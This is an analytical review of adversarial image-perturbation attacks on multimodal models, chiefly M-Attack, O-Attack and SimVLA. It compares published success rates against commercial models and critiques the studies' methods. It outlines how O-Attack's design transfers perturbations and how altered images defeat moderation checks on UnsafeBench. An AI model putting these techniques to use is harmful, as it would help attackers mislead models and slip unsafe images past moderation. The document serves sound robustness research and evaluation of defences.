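Nie and colleagues reran M-Attack in 2026 with the original code, budget and three surrogates. They used 1,000 pictures and reached the commercial models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many developers' models. The results therefore apply to the models themselves, without any extra checks a consumer app might include.

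The short model labels can be misleading. "Claude 4.6" is Claude Sonnet 4.6, and "Gemini 3.1" is a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so neither result applies to every model with that version number. The main results refer to Grok 4.3, but the list of exact versions gives Grok 4.1 Fast. Several of the ten models labeled commercial, including Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K2.5, can also be downloaded by anyone.

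| Developer | 2025 target and M-Attack success, threshold 0.3 | 2026 target and M-Attack success, threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5: 95% | GPT-5.4: 29.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 37% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 42.8% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 78% | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: 38.2% |

The drop from 95% to 29.1% looks like a large gain in robustness, but the stricter threshold must explain some of it. The average scores that Nie and colleagues published make it possible to work out how much it could explain. Let a be the share of pictures that scored above 0.5 and b the share that scored between 0.3 and 0.5. Then

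average score ≥ 0.5·a + 0.3·b

Against GPT-5.4, 29.1% of M-Attack's pictures succeeded by scoring above 0.5, and the average score was 0.325. With that average, at most about 60% of the pictures could have scored between the 2025 threshold and 0.5, so no more than 89% could have passed the 2025 threshold. The real figure is probably well below 89%, which would require every success to score barely above 0.5 and every complete failure to score 0.

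At 8/255, M-Attack succeeded on 82% of pictures with GPT-4o in 2025 and on 16% with GPT-5.4 in 2026. By the same calculation, at most 60% of the 2026 pictures could have passed the older threshold, so the change in threshold can't explain the whole drop. GPT-5.4 may be harder to fool, but the goal pictures and the judge may also have differed.

Anthropic's models show no such improvement. M-Attack succeeded more often against Claude Sonnet 4.6 than against Claude 3.5 or Claude 3.7, even though the threshold for success was stricter. Because the 2025 test used only 100 pictures, the difference from Claude 3.7 could be due to chance, but the difference from Claude 3.5 is too large for that.

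Different teams can also get very different results from the same attack. AnyAttack, which trains a network to generate perturbations, succeeded on 42% of pictures with GPT-4o in the 2025 tests. In the 2026 tests, it succeeded on 2.3% with GPT-5.4 and on no more than 4.7% with any of 24 models. These included LLaVA v1.6, which predates the newer commercial models, so the two teams probably set up AnyAttack differently. M-Attack shows no sign of a similar problem, since it succeeded on 73.9% of pictures with LLaVA v1.6.

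### How O-Attack improves on M-Attack

Nie and colleagues introduced O-Attack in the same study. Earlier attacks on multimodal models usually matched only the surrogate's last-layer output. O-Attack matches several late layers at once, and also moves the altered picture towards captions describing the goal and away from captions describing the original. It randomly switches off small parts of the surrogates while computing the perturbation, so that the result doesn't depend on any one part.

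It also rewards agreement between surrogates. For each kind of similarity, it maximises

average similarity − λ · variance

where the average and variance cover all the surrogates and altered copies of the picture, and λ sets the penalty for disagreement. A perturbation with similarities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 on three surrogates has the same average as one with 0.6 on all three. The variance term favours the second, which is more likely to work on a fourth model.

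The table gives success rates at 16/255 with the 0.5 threshold. The M-Attack team developed M-Attack-V2, while other groups developed FOA-Attack and MPCAttack.

| Attack | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 29.1% | 42.8% | 38.2% | 36.2% |
| FOA-Attack | 35.0% | 50.2% | 48.3% | 44.0% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 46.5% | 76.4% | 66.7% | 65.5% |
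| MPCAttack | 43.5% | 76.7% | 77.6% | 64.6% |
| O-Attack | 77.2% | 81.6% | 80.9% | 77.1% |

Much of O-Attack's lead over M-Attack may come from extra computation. M-Attack uses one altered copy of the picture per step, so 300 steps on three surrogates require 900 gradients. O-Attack uses ten copies per step and needs 9,000. On the six models that Nie and colleagues used for most of their detailed tests, M-Attack averaged 39.7%, M-Attack-V2 69.2% and O-Attack 81.4%. M-Attack-V2 also uses ten copies per step, with four surrogates, so O-Attack's 12-point lead over it is better evidence for O-Attack's design than the 42-point lead over M-Attack.

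A version of O-Attack without the extra layers, the captions or the random switching still averaged 59.8%, about halfway between M-Attack and the full attack. Adding the late image layers to a version that already used captions raised the average from 60.7% to 71.2%, and adding the random switching raised it to 81.4%. These gains are less exact than the decimals imply. The reduced versions' rates on each model are all whole percentages, which suggests they were tested on about 100 pictures, while the full attack was tested on 1,000.

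Nie and colleagues also compared settings on the same six models. The amount of random switching they chose had a success rate of 81.4%, compared with 72.7% to 75.8% for three alternatives. O-Attack makes each picture without using the target's answers, but those answers may have influenced its design. This doesn't seem to be a serious problem, because O-Attack still led the next-best attack by 10 points on 14 other models, averaging 81.7%.

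Keeping a model's parameters private provided little protection. O-Attack's success rate averaged 81% on the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok models and 87% on seven open models that Nie and colleagues ran on their own computers. Its lowest rate on any of the 24 models was 49.2%, on ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite, where no earlier attack had exceeded 23.4%. All the O-Attack rates come from its developers, but their public code would let others repeat the tests.

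### Smaller perturbations

O-Attack's advantage is clearest at small budgets. The averages below cover GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Grok, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K2.5.

| Budget | M-Attack, GPT-5.4 | O-Attack, GPT-5.4 | M-Attack, six-model average | O-Attack, six-model average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 16% | 52% | 12.2% | 47.7% |
| 12/255 | 28% | 64% | 29.7% | 67.3% |
| 16/255 | 29.1% | 77.2% | 39.7% | 81.4% |

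Nie and colleagues report using 1,000 pictures, but all 60 of their results for individual models at 8/255 and 12/255 are whole percentages. That would be extremely unlikely with 1,000 pictures, so these tests probably used about 100 too. A rate such as 52% could then be off by about ten points in either direction, which is far too little to explain the difference between the two attacks.

At 16/255, O-Attack's root mean square change was about 10.9 on the 0 to 255 scale, compared with 10.1 for M-Attack and 12.0 for MPCAttack, so its advantage doesn't come from using much more of the budget. But halving the budget reduced O-Attack's successes by more than a third. The drop varied by model, with the success rate falling from 86% to 57% on Grok and from 80% to 25% on Kimi K2.5. Nie and colleagues didn't test 4/255, the main budget that Wang, Zheng and colleagues recommend for classifiers.

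### Questions, reasoning and moderation

An altered picture is more useful to an attacker if it works whatever the user asks. Nie and colleagues tested this with VQA v2.0, a collection of questions about photographs. The six models' average accuracy fell from 60.7% on unaltered pictures to 29.3% with M-Attack and 16.1% with O-Attack. Assuming the attacks corrected no errors, M-Attack turned about 52% of the correct answers into wrong ones, and O-Attack about 73%. Any wrong answer counts in this test, so some of the loss may come from image degradation.

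More reasoning doesn't reliably protect a model from these attacks. Nie and colleagues attacked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at five levels of reasoning effort, from none to extra high, and found no consistent drop in success. On GPT-5.5, O-Attack's success rate rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% with high effort. Nie and colleagues suggest that reasoning can strengthen the model's mistake, but a six-point difference is weak evidence for that if the test used only about 100 pictures. Li, Zhao and colleagues had found the same lack of protection in 2025, when M-Attack succeeded on 35% of pictures with Claude 3.7's reasoning mode and on 37% without it. They attribute this to the model reasoning only in text, after the same visual component has misread the picture.

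The same weakness affects moderation. On UnsafeBench, a test set for image moderation, GPT-5.5 flagged 76.3% of the unaltered unsafe pictures but only 9.1% of those altered with O-Attack, while Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell from 65.7% to 1.0%, averaged over four kinds of content. Both models missed many of the unaltered pictures, so neither would have been reliable enough alone even without an attack. The test covered a single model's verdict, not a whole moderation system.

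### Classifier surrogates

Some researchers still use ordinary classifiers to attack multimodal models. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (Niu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) introduced GGS, an attack that raises a classifier's loss for the correct label. At each step, it averages gradients from several nearby points and uses the gradient at one point to choose the direction of the next. Like RAP, it searches for perturbations that still work when the picture changes slightly.

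Niu and colleagues tested GGS on multimodal models and commercial cloud services only as an untargeted attack. Its results are therefore not comparable with those of M-Attack and O-Attack, which target a particular scene.

Classifier surrogates can also support targeted attacks, as S4ST showed on Google, Azure and Baidu. With CLIP as the surrogate, however, an attacker can target a whole scene, including what people in it are doing. In one example from Nie and colleagues, an altered picture of an ostrich led models to describe people riding an elephant through a river.

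### Changing the caption as well as the picture

*On Success and Simplicity* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents SimVLA, an attack that changes both a picture and its caption. It replaces one word of the caption and perturbs the picture by up to 2/255, using ALBEF, an open image-text model, as the surrogate. Ren and colleagues then asked each target whether the picture and caption matched, and counted the attack as successful if the answer was "mismatch".

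The table compares SimVLA with the weakest of the three earlier attacks in the same test. The first four models received 5,000 pairs per attack, and the last two received 1,000.

| Target model | Weakest earlier attack | SimVLA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 61.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.4% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 18.0% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 22.7% | 49.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.5% | 56.4% |
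| GPT-5.5 | 19.2% | 45.2% |

These figures are weak evidence that the models misread the pictures. If SimVLA changes "dog" to "horse" in the caption of a dog photo, a model that answers "mismatch" is right. Ren and colleagues instructed the models to overlook small differences but to report a mismatch if the caption contradicted a main object. A model that read both the picture and the caption correctly could therefore have a high "attack success rate".

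Ren and colleagues' tests on CLIP suggest that changing a word matters more than perturbing the picture. They measured how often an attack stopped CLIP from ranking the correct caption first for a picture. An ordinary PGD attack, which changed only the picture, succeeded 8.3% of the time. An established method that changed only one word succeeded 29.2% of the time, and SimVLA succeeded 52.5% of the time.

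Ren and colleagues also report no mismatch rate for unaltered pairs. On GPT-4.1, even the weakest attack scored about 61%, so these models may have rejected many correct captions even without an attack. The study concludes from the GPT-5 models' lower rates that they are more robust than the GPT-4.1 models, but those rates could equally mean that the small GPT-5 models accept loose captions more readily. Testing the original pairs, then the changed caption with the original picture, would distinguish between these explanations.

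### Wrong descriptions and jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do something its developers trained it to refuse, such as giving instructions for a crime. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues looked for images that would each jailbreak several multimodal models and reported a negative result in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2025).

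This is consistent with the high success rates of M-Attack and O-Attack, because the attacks have different goals. To change a description, the attacker only has to make the picture's embedding resemble that of another scene. The language component can then work as intended and still give a wrong answer. A jailbreak has to change how the language component responds to a request. CLIP is trained to recognize what pictures show, so its embeddings have no obvious direction that would make another company's model violate its rules.

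Different image encoders are also likely to represent a street market in similar ways, whereas when a model refuses a request depends on how its developer trained it. If this explanation is right, perturbations that alter descriptions should keep transferring better than perturbations that cause jailbreaks. However, a failed search can't prove that transferable jailbreaks don't exist, and Lin, Paren and colleagues have since proposed a method for producing them (*FORCE*, 2026).

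The distinction is little reassurance for moderation. To get a forbidden picture approved, an attacker only needs to make the model misdescribe it. Even a model that follows its instructions perfectly will approve a violent picture if it mistakes the picture for a decorated kitchen.

### Defences

There is little evidence about which defences would work for proprietary multimodal models. Ren and colleagues tested JPEG compression and coarser colours against SimVLA attacks on CLIP. JPEG compression reduced the attack's success rate only from 52.5% to 49.7%, and coarser colours reduced it to 50.7%. SimVLA also changes a word in the caption, which neither defence could undo, so the results offer little evidence about how either would perform against an attack such as O-Attack, which changes only the picture.

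The same problem affects the test of TeCoA and FARE, two adversarially trained versions of CLIP. SimVLA succeeded 64.6% of the time on TeCoA and 52.2% on FARE, compared with 52.5% on ordinary CLIP. Adversarial training on images does not protect against a changed word, and it may also have made the models worse at matching captions in general.

Nie and colleagues did not test O-Attack against a purifier or an adversarially trained image encoder. Both defences would be worth testing, with some attacks computed through them, because purifiers that stopped blind attacks on classifiers often failed when the attacker knew about them. An adversarially trained encoder might do better, since perturbations from ordinary surrogates had little effect on adversarially trained classifiers, but the attacker could respond by using a robust version of CLIP as the surrogate.

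When shown altered pictures, Qwen 3.5 described a "digitally manipulated scene", Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite a "surreal, composite image", and Seed 2.0 Lite a "distorted, glitched image". A service could therefore use a cheaper check, asking the model directly whether a picture looks altered and sending suspicious ones to a person. The examples don't show how often this would catch an attack or how many ordinary collages, filtered photos and damaged files it would flag. An attacker could also include the same question when testing a perturbation on open models.
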